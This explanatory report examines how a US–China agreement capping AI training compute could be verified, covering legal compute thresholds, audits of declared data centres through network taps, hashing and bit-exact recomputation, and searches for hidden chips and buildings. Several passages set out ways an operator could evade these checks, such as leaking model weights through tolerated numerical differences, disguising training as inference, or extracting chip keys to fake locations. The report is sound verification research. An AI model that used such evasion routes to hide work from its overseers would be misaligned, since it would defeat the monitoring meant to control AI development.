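| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model | One indicator, alongside what the model can generate |
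| EU guidelines, modified model | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Compute spent on the modification | Indicator that the modifier has a provider's duties |
| California's frontier AI act (SB 53) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Passed in September 2025, effective January 2026 |
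| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Unclear for fine-tuning | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The EU uses two definitions of training compute, a narrow one for the 10²³ threshold and a broad one for the 10²⁵ threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the lower threshold, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains the one-third rule. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The American executive order left more open, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that it did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

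A Chinese delegation would have less domestic law to draw on. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public and set no threshold for training compute.

France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to spare local companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change it without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A cluster of 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10²⁵ operations in 18 days.

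### Better algorithms and fixed limits

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. Erben and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation training run in two years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Across the plausible range, the two-year reduction would be between threefold and almost thirtyfold. The study's data end in 2023, and Erben and colleagues warn that the trend can't be measured reliably for the largest models because experiments on them are too expensive.

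Training after the main run can add to the problem. On a standard test of school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45 to 68 per cent through fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2 per cent as much compute as the model's original training. A developer can also let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, which uses no training compute.

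Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold need not mark a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Because training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, they recommend raising the EU figure to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The AI Act lets the Commission separately designate a smaller model that proves dangerous. This approach works for a regulator watching a growing industry, but it works poorly for a cap. If the United States and China agreed not to exceed 10²⁶, the largest runs would stop growing, so their growth could no longer guide revisions to the threshold.

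A better defence of a fixed cap is that it would still slow development. When compute grows 4.5 times a year and better algorithms halve the compute required every eight months, the combined effect is equivalent to compute growing almost 13 times a year. With compute fixed, the algorithms alone would be equivalent to growth of about 2.8 times a year. Algorithms might also improve more slowly if researchers could not test them in ever larger runs, although a cap on single runs would still allow many small experiments.

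The importance of the objection depends on the purpose of the limit. A cap meant to slow a race can still be useful if it loses some of its effect. A cap meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall, perhaps by a factor of eight in two years, and lower limits are harder to verify. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 293 days, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to account for clusters of that size. The two governments would also have to negotiate each reduction or agree in advance on a schedule based on a trend that nobody can measure well.

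### Limits on chips, power or workloads

Governments could limit something easier to observe than FLOP, most directly the number of chips at a site. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16,384 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, however the operator classifies the work. A plain count favours the side with better chips, because a slow chip uses as much of the allowance as a fast one. The delegations could instead add up the chips' peak speeds, as Executive Order 14110 did when it required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s. Even then, the side with better memory and networks would get more training out of the same total. A chip cap would also limit ordinary services to customers, which both governments may want to avoid.

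An advantage of capping electrical power is that a large grid connection is hard to hide. Ten megawatts can supply about 14,000 H100s at 700 watts each, not counting cooling. If the other side's chips perform half as many operations per unit of energy, the same ten megawatts give it half the compute. The cap would therefore hurt a country with plentiful electricity but less efficient chips. It would also loosen with every generation of hardware, as a FLOP limit does when algorithms improve.

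A limit on the type of workload would let operators keep serving customers while restricting large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest building this limit into the network. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow link can easily carry text, but a training run spread over many such groups would have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, these come to 800 gigabytes per update at two bytes each. Sending that much over a slow enough link is impractical, unless developers learn to compress the corrections or exchange them less often. The groups could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, since those are text, so the limit would restrict updates much more than inference. The limit would probably suit a side with many older chips, because it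 could keep using them for most of the work.

Governments could also combine these limits, for instance by capping both the number of chips at a site and the FLOP used for training. The hardware formula with published peak speeds is probably the easiest starting point for a first technical meeting, because the two sides can discuss it without revealing anything about their models.

### A model glossary

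The Chinese terms below follow common technical usage and have no agreed diplomatic status. This section uses the broader definition wherever a narrower one would favour the side with more chips.

| English | Chinese | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 智能算力 | Specialised AI chips, with the servers and data centres that house them |
| FLOP | 浮点运算次数 | A total number of operations, each counted equally at any precision |
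| FLOP per second | 每秒浮点运算次数 | The speed of a chip or cluster |
| Utilisation | 算力利用率 | Operations performed divided by the most the chips could have performed |
| Training | 训练 | Computation that changes a model's parameters; the counted total also includes attempts for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data |
| Fine-tuning | 微调 | Further training of an existing model |
| Inference | 推理 | Running a model without changing its parameters |
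| Active parameters | 激活参数 | The parameters a model uses for a given token |
| Synthetic data | 合成数据 | Training examples produced by an AI model, including any the developer discards |
| Distillation | 蒸馏 | Training one model to imitate another; the teacher's scoring counts, its earlier training does not |
| Verification | 核查 | Checking a claim against evidence that could show it to be false |

Three terms need care in translation. 推理 means both "inference" and "reasoning", so a clause exempting 推理 from a training limit might seem to exempt the training of reasoning models. The clause should instead say "running a model without updating its parameters" in both languages. 算力 can refer to hardware or to its speed. China's 2023 action plan for computing infrastructure set its national target for 算力 in operations per second, but a limit on a training run needs a total number of operations. For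 "verification", arms-control texts use 核查, while engineers often write 验证, which can also mean testing whether a program works.

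## Checking claims at a declared data centre

Suppose the operator of a declared site, meaning a data centre that its state has listed and opened to agreed checks, makes this claim:

> These 10,000 chips run only inference, and only on the approved model.

Two governments might want a promise to run only existing models because companies could keep serving customers while they paused training new ones. A verifier can check where the answers came from by rerunning some of the customers' requests, but showing that the chips did nothing else is much harder.

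The idea of checking AI work by repeating it owes much to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, the source of the sampling arithmetic above. Baker and colleagues describe a verifier re-running randomly chosen segments of the declared work on trusted computers and checking whether the results at least approximately match the claimed ones. They warn that a developer might forge records of work it never did, so the verifier would need further tests. Repeating training is also slow. One minute of work by 10,000 chips would take 100 similar chips about 100 minutes, if they had enough memory for it. Inference is easier to start with because a single customer's request involves far less work.

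*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) starts there. This working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya calls it a draft and asks specialists to point out errors. He wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, a 1 per cent budget for the equipment at this site would be $3 million.

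### The declaration and the seals

The declaration lists the chips by serial number and position, the software they use, and a hash of the approved model. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The operator can therefore commit to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

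Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology. Seals on the servers show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its plans, partly during construction, to rule out hidden rooms. These measures show that the listed chips are in the hall and stay there, if inspectors return often enough to notice a swap.

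Cankaya would also have guards or sensors continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables, the people who enter, and any radio signals or sound from the servers. The rest of the procedure depends on this, since a recorder on the data cables cannot detect a drive that someone carries out in a bag.

### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway with taps on every link between the cluster and the outside world. Equipment at the entrance decrypts a customer's request, which then passes through the gateway to the chips. The answer takes the same route back. The gateway computes a hash of each small group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the data for as long as the agreement requires.

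Suppose a customer asks the model for a chicken recipe on Tuesday. The verifier receives the hashes that day but can't read the exchange from them. If the verifier asks to audit the exchange on Friday, the operator has to produce the same recipe, because any other text would give different hashes. Matching hashes therefore prove that nobody has altered the record since Tuesday, but not that the approved model wrote the recipe.

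The gateway also overwrites optional packet fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the operator could hide messages in details of the transmission that the hashes do not cover. Customers would wait slightly longer for their answers.

So far this is a design. Its designers tested part of the processing in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They say the complete system still needs testing, including by specialists who try to defeat it.

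### Repeating the work

The verifier chooses which records to audit after it has received the hashes, so the operator cannot prepare just those records for the audit. The sample can be small. If each of the 10,000 chips processes 2,000 tokens a second, the site handles about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If an average request and its answer total 6,000 tokens, that is almost 290 million requests. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random audits would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, repeating those 3,200 requests takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H200 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in less than three hours.

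*If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post that explains Cankaya's plan to general readers, describes one audit. The verifier asks for an output by its number and hash. The operator copies the original request, the model weights and a description of the job into a sealed audit room inside the data centre. There, two computers, one supplied by the verifier and one by the operator, each repeat the calculation. The verifier's machine can also examine the text, for example to see whether it contains instructions for a weapon. If the output matches its hash and obeys the agreement, the verifier's machine sends out a signed message confirming both.

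A match requires the repeated answer to be identical, and AI chips do not always seem to give identical answers. They add up long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, on a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A tiny difference of this kind can occasionally change the next word a model produces.

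The verifier could accept approximate matches, but the operator could then hide information in the tolerated differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with good statistical checks, a fully loaded cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a trillion-parameter model, or about a terabyte, in under three days. This estimate is for a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, but they still consider such leakage the largest remaining weakness of their gateway.

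Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of these differences are not random. He ran models on rented Nvidia chips, using two common programs for inference without modifying them. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when he kept the conditions the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as low-precision integers, and he traced the problem to software that added partial results in whatever order they arrived. To reproduce an output, the verifier needs to know five things:

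- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together in each batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number for each step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. In a test on a model with 4 billion parameters, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values he compared in an attention block, the part of a model that relates words to one another. With such a program, the verifier in a bilateral agreement would not need the same chips as the operator.

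The evidence may be too narrow for the claim being checked at the data centre. All the experiments used Nvidia chips, so a Chinese site with Huawei hardware would need a similar study first, although Cankaya expects the approach to carry over to other manufacturers. His imitation program handles dense models, but most frontier models are mixtures of experts. He did get identical results when he repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on real chips. He did not test training, where chips more often add numbers in an unpredictable order.

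The computing power needed for imitation is also uncertain. Cankaya estimates that about three large server processors could do the raw calculations for 3,200 audits in a day, and that imitating the order of the additions would raise this to at least 30. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computation, which would mean about 30,000 processors. The two estimates may describe different tasks, because Cankaya imitates the rounding and not the whole chip. A trial on a frontier-sized model would help to settle the question.

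### When the results do not match

If one in 10,000 honest repetitions fails for an innocent reason, 3,200 audits a day will produce a mismatch about every three days. Cankaya mentions two possible causes, cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and audit software that misjudges an unusual case. Audits deter cheating less if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

He therefore recommends extensive tests before deployment, so that both sides know what ordinary faults look like. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps, like those for false alarms, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details open and asks arms-control specialists for help. The forum post suggests either a third computer in the audit room that belongs to a neutral party or a team of people who come to examine the data.

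The verifier would probably learn more from the pattern of mismatches than from any single one. Suppose one request fails the check, and the operator finds that its log gives the batch size as 31 when it was 32. The outputs match once the number is corrected. This is a plausible clerical error, and the verifier can audit a few dozen neighbouring records to see whether it recurs. If 40 mismatches in a month all come from the same six servers, the operator has more to explain. The agreement would have to limit how many corrections the operator may try, because an operator who can keep adjusting the records might eventually find a version that produces matching outputs.

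### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Even a perfect score on these audits shows only that the recorded answers came from the approved model. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at a cluster's boundary do not directly prevent hidden work inside it. The taps are meant to stop the results from leaving, so a developer could still train a new model and keep it in the building until the agreement expired.

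The earlier method of accounting for chip-hours also applies here. If the requests took up 70 per cent of the site's capacity over 90 days, the remaining 30 per cent could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, just below the limit that Cole and Chen chose for training. An honest operator may well have this much spare capacity, because demand falls at night and companies buy chips before they need them. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the chips reported as idle were not in use.

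Power meters are one source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of hidden work: the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. Meters are simple and engineers can add them to existing servers, but they are imprecise. A 5 per cent error in the estimate of total work could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a quarter.

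Experts disagree about how well such readings can distinguish training from inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between the two as something that can be verified now or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart expect the classification to be difficult when a state tries to disguise its work, although temporary access to the operator's code could help. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers describes software by Rahman and Tajdari that detects training from memory use and power consumption, and a way to build versions that recognise disguised training. This supports the more optimistic view, but a well-funded opponent has more time and more ways to disguise training than the people who design a test set. The verifier also has to trust the chip if the readings come from the chip's own counters.

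The contents of a chip's memory are another kind of evidence. A chip that serves the approved model should hold that model's weights and little else that is large. The verifier could ask for snapshots of the memory and compare them with the declaration. It could also send the chip enough random data to fill its memory, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for the data back. This memory wipe would interrupt the operator's service, so the verifier could probably do it only occasionally. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on such wipes.

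Taps between the chips inside the cluster would reveal more than taps further away, such as at the cluster's boundary, because training makes chips exchange far more data than inference does. But they would also be harder to install. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest version of these taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips, which is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips.

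A monitoring device attached to each chip or server could check the work more closely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such processors, which issue verifiable "receipts" showing what data a chip processed and how. Together, the receipts would describe how a model or an answer was produced. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But the verifier would need a very large number of these devices, and each would sit close to the operator's most valuable data.

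Exact repetition also helps a little in detecting hidden work. Because rounding depends on the number of requests in a batch, repeating a calculation can reveal that the operator processed 40 requests together but reported only 32. This works only with software that rounds differently for different batch sizes. The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed software for its V4 models that gives the same result whatever the batch size, which makes an answer easier to reproduce but removes the trace that an extra request would leave. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use software that leaves the trace.

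### Attestation by the chips themselves

All this equipment is meant to infer from outside what a chip is doing, but the chip could instead report it directly. Baker and colleagues propose building on two existing security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets several parties submit encrypted data to a program they have all inspected, and prevents anyone from seeing more than the agreed result.

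At the inference-only site, the approved system software would sign a certificate for each answer, stating which model and input produced it. The verifier would check the signature and compare the model's hash with the declaration. Secure boot might also stop the operator from deleting certificates or switching off the reporting. The certificates would then cover all of the chip's time, not just the recorded requests, giving a more complete view than any external device offers.

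Limited versions exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations. But companies designed Confidential Computing mainly to protect customers from criminals and careless cloud providers. Under a treaty, the attacker may be the chip's owner, possibly with help from a government and the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024, and that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

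### Six layers

Baker and colleagues organise the possible evidence into six layers. A complete layer would cover the whole problem by itself, including the search for undeclared sites, so several would provide backup. The table applies the six layers to the inference-only claim.

| Layer | What it could show at this site | Main weakness | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
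| Security features in chips | Which model and input produced each answer | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer | Limited versions are common; strong ones need new designs |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between machines fits the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware around the chips | The taps and the analysis need development |
| Physical sensors, with recomputation | Whether answers are reproducible and how hard the chips worked | Imprecise readings | The sensors and the analysis need development |
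| Whistle-blower programmes | Staff reports of hidden training | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what the chips did | Some people lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Communications or sources that contradict the declaration | Hard for others to confirm | Already established |

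They give no dates or probabilities for the three technical layers. They judge that a capable state could probably get around all of them until research and infrastructure advance substantially, while the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance at short notice. Cankaya's plan combines parts of two layers, using network taps to record the work and recomputation to check it.

The layers are not fully independent, because the taps, the power meters and the seals all rely on guards and cameras to keep people away from the equipment. If three layers each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violator would escape all three less than 3 per cent of the time. If one corrupt guard can defeat all three, the chance of escape could be much closer to 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that defeating the equipment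 takes accomplices, any of whom might talk.

Human inspectors can make up for some missing technology. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a representative of the verifier could examine sensitive data in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they remember. Inspectors can follow up an odd result, which a fixed program cannot, but they can't examine thousands of requests a day. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI auditors whose memory the two sides would erase afterwards, though the two governments would then have to agree on another complicated system.

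### Equipment that neither side trusts

To detect violations, a verifier needs access to the operator's traffic, weights and chips, but that access could also expose the operator's secrets. At a Chinese site, the Chinese may suspect that an American-built monitoring device steals weights, while the Americans may suspect that a Chinese-built one falsifies reports for the operator.

Joint design is the obvious response. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same devices, keep them as simple as possible, publish the designs, and limit how much data each device can send. Each side could then examine the finished devices to see whether they match the design. Cankaya is more pessimistic. He would treat any processor as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it had manufactured it at home. In support of such caution, Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026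 review by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. (Taken literally, Cankaya's rule would cause trouble for Washington too, because TSMC makes many of the most advanced American processors in Taiwan.)

Random selection can make tampering riskier. Suppose the verifier delivers 100 identical taps, and the operator picks 50 at random to take apart and installs the rest. If the verifier has doctored five, the chance that all five escape inspection is about 3 per cent, but if it has doctored only one, the chance is 50 per cent. Random selection therefore works better against tampering that requires many doctored devices than against a single spy device, which may be enough to steal a model. The method also assumes that the engineers would recognise the tampering.

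Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid shared trust altogether. In their gateway, the verifier's own processor computes the hashes. That processor sees sensitive data, so its messages to the verifier pass through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that sends part of the light down a second fibre to the operator. The operator computes the same hashes and can see whether anything else has left the building. A separate device under the operator's control evens out the timing of the messages, in case the timing carries information.

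Some steps need random numbers that neither side can choose. To produce one, the verifier's device and the operator's device each pick a number and commit to it before either number is revealed. They then reveal both numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers was picked at random.

If each of 3,200 daily audits in the sealed room releases only a pass or a fail, the verifier receives 3,200 bits a day. Sending a terabyte of weights that way would take almost 7 million years. But a password or encryption key is much shorter, so the operator would still want to inspect the messages and keep unnecessary secrets out of the room.

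Another option is a neutral facility, such as the small "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding space, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. One scheme that Harack and colleagues propose includes a similar data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

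Location is part of the difficulty, because operators would have to send their weights abroad if the facility were in Singapore or Geneva. Under Cankaya's plan, confidential data does not leave the monitored building even when encrypted, which operators would probably find easier to accept. A neutral host would also have to buy its AI chips, most likely from a company in one of the two countries. Exact repetition on ordinary processors could be especially useful here, because each side could bring a slower machine that it trusts, and if both machines reproduce the answer, neither side has to trust the other's.

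### What engineers have built

The complete audit procedure is still a proposal, but two pilots are under way, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. The system compares answers using DiFR, a statistical method that allows for small numerical differences, so the answers don't have to match exactly. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team decides how to test the verification methods, tries to defeat them, and publishes its findings even when they are negative. This should make the results more credible than a company's test of its own product. Amodo's account reports no results from either project and names no Chinese partner.

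Funding for equipment that states might have to rely on has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for attached monitoring devices in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for a wider range of hardware after an announcement in 2025.

Two workshops give an idea of the engineers' progress. On 17 May 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together specialists in machine learning, cryptography and hardware security in San Francisco. The meeting was private, but the page for the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists agenda questions that include how to detect large unreported training runs, which physical signals an operator cannot fake, and how to test a verification system against people trying to evade it. These questions are basic to checking a claim that a data centre runs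 only inference. The 11 speakers listed came from institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, held the other workshop, a two-day meeting in Berkeley for about 40 people from companies, universities and research groups. They largely agreed that the first system built should have operators declare their work and verifiers check it, using devices added to existing data centres and a separate cluster that could release very little information. Several participants wanted to build small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. The group also discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers, and concluded that mainland China had practically no community working on AI verification for treaties.

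## Looking for undeclared chips and data centres

Even perfect audits of declared sites cannot show that the list of sites is complete. To find an undeclared data centre, inspectors need evidence that is independent of the declaration.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI chips into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposed verification schemes into these tasks and found that most attention goes to sites already under monitoring. As the forbidden amount of compute shrinks, inspections at monitored sites change little technically because inspectors check each chip anyway. Tracking new chips stays feasible because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search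 for hidden chips to fail first, because it becomes much harder when a site is small enough to look like an ordinary building and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size.

If every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. But the paper assumes that each country enforces the rules at home and does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

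The possible evidence differs in scale and in who controls it:

| Evidence | What it can detect | Smallest useful scale | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that left a factory but are not at any declared site | A single batch, if the records are honest | Chip and memory makers, server builders, customs offices |
| Chip registry | A registered chip that has disappeared | One chip | The registry's operator and the chips' owners |
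| Location checks | A chip that has moved or stopped replying | One chip with a secure key | Whoever runs the timing servers |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment, running fans | About 10 megawatts | Governments and imagery companies |
| Electricity data | A large load that hardly varies | About 10 megawatts, among many similar loads | Grid operators |
| Intelligence | Purchases, messages, vibrations near a suspected site | Unknown to the public | Intelligence agencies |
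| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Almost anything that staff have seen | Depends on how many people know | Current and former staff |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because the supply chain is narrow. The verifier would add up the chips that factories produced, subtract those that inspectors had counted or that owners had proved they scrapped, and investigate the difference. If factories produced a million chips and inspectors could account for 990,000, 10,000 would be missing, but a 1 per cent error in the production figure could also explain a gap of that size.

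Using public data, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It had identified the data centres of only 15 per cent, although it had looked only for large ones. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, it assigned 1.12 million to China as a single group. The others belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have at most about a million chips, but that many chips could also fill a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000.

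A registry would keep such accounts up to date by recording each chip's owner and location and requiring the owner to report any transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. Existing chips would have to enter the registry through declarations, and the registry alone cannot prove that these are complete.

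Location checks could make it harder to enter false locations in the registry. A server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore measures a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 600 kilometres. It could have come from a data centre in southern Malaysia, but not from one in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need a round trip of at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

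It could, however, extract the secret key and install that key in a computer near the server, which is the main weakness that Scher and Thiergart identify. Many existing chips cannot perform the check. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that engineers cannot add it to chips without suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The check also would not find a chip that was never registered. It would be most useful for noticing that a large group of known chips had stopped replying.

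### Looking for the buildings

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually makes the building recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power. They expect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

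Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection works well for data centres above about 10 megawatts, based on a single study by Joshua Clymer (2025). Clymer's program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building, and they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

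Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. An image from August 2026 showed coloured traces around one building's cooling fans, which was part of why Epoch AI judged the building to be operating. (Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour.) Infrared images can add evidence of heat, but they do not show what kind of computer produced it.

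Most of these methods would fail to detect an underwater data centre once it was running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that in most open coastal waters even 200 megawatts of waste heat would warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies. Construction would be much easier to notice, because it needs pressure vessels from a small number of shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 submarine cable-laying ships. Repairs would also be frequent and difficult. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

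Electricity records might reveal a data centre in a building that looks normal from above. A cluster in constant use draws nearly the same power at noon and at midnight, unlike an office. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Grid operators in the country under suspicion hold the records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

Intelligence agencies have other sources, but these have limits too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heaviest traffic in a training run normally stays inside the cluster, where outsiders cannot intercept it. Seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site. The sensors can therefore help confirm a suspicion but are poorly suited to searching a country.

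### People who know

A hidden data centre needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them might report it. To encourage them, Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial violations with 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling.

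Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against private organisations but not against states, because one government cannot easily reach insiders in another's secret project. This seriously limits their use in a US–China agreement. An engineer in Inner Mongolia who told American inspectors about a hidden data hall would risk prosecution for espionage, and so might an American who revealed a classified cluster to Beijing. Both governments would have to legalise reporting to a joint body and protect the people who reported. A milder option is to interview technicians at declared sites. Inspectors could ask where else they had worked that year and compare the answers, though a government could coach its staff or keep anyone who had worked at the hidden site out of the interviews.

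### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Imagine 10,000 H100s in a building that is not on any list. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, they draw 14 megawatts. Other estimates differ somewhat: Koopmanschap and Barten give about 10 megawatts for a site of this size, while the figure that Teague and colleagues use for 100,000 H100s implies 15. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware formula gives the time needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

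10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 25.3 million seconds, or 293 days

Fourteen megawatts is above the level at which Clymer's program began to miss data centres, so a verifier would have a good chance of noticing a purpose-built site. Recognising it as an AI site is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

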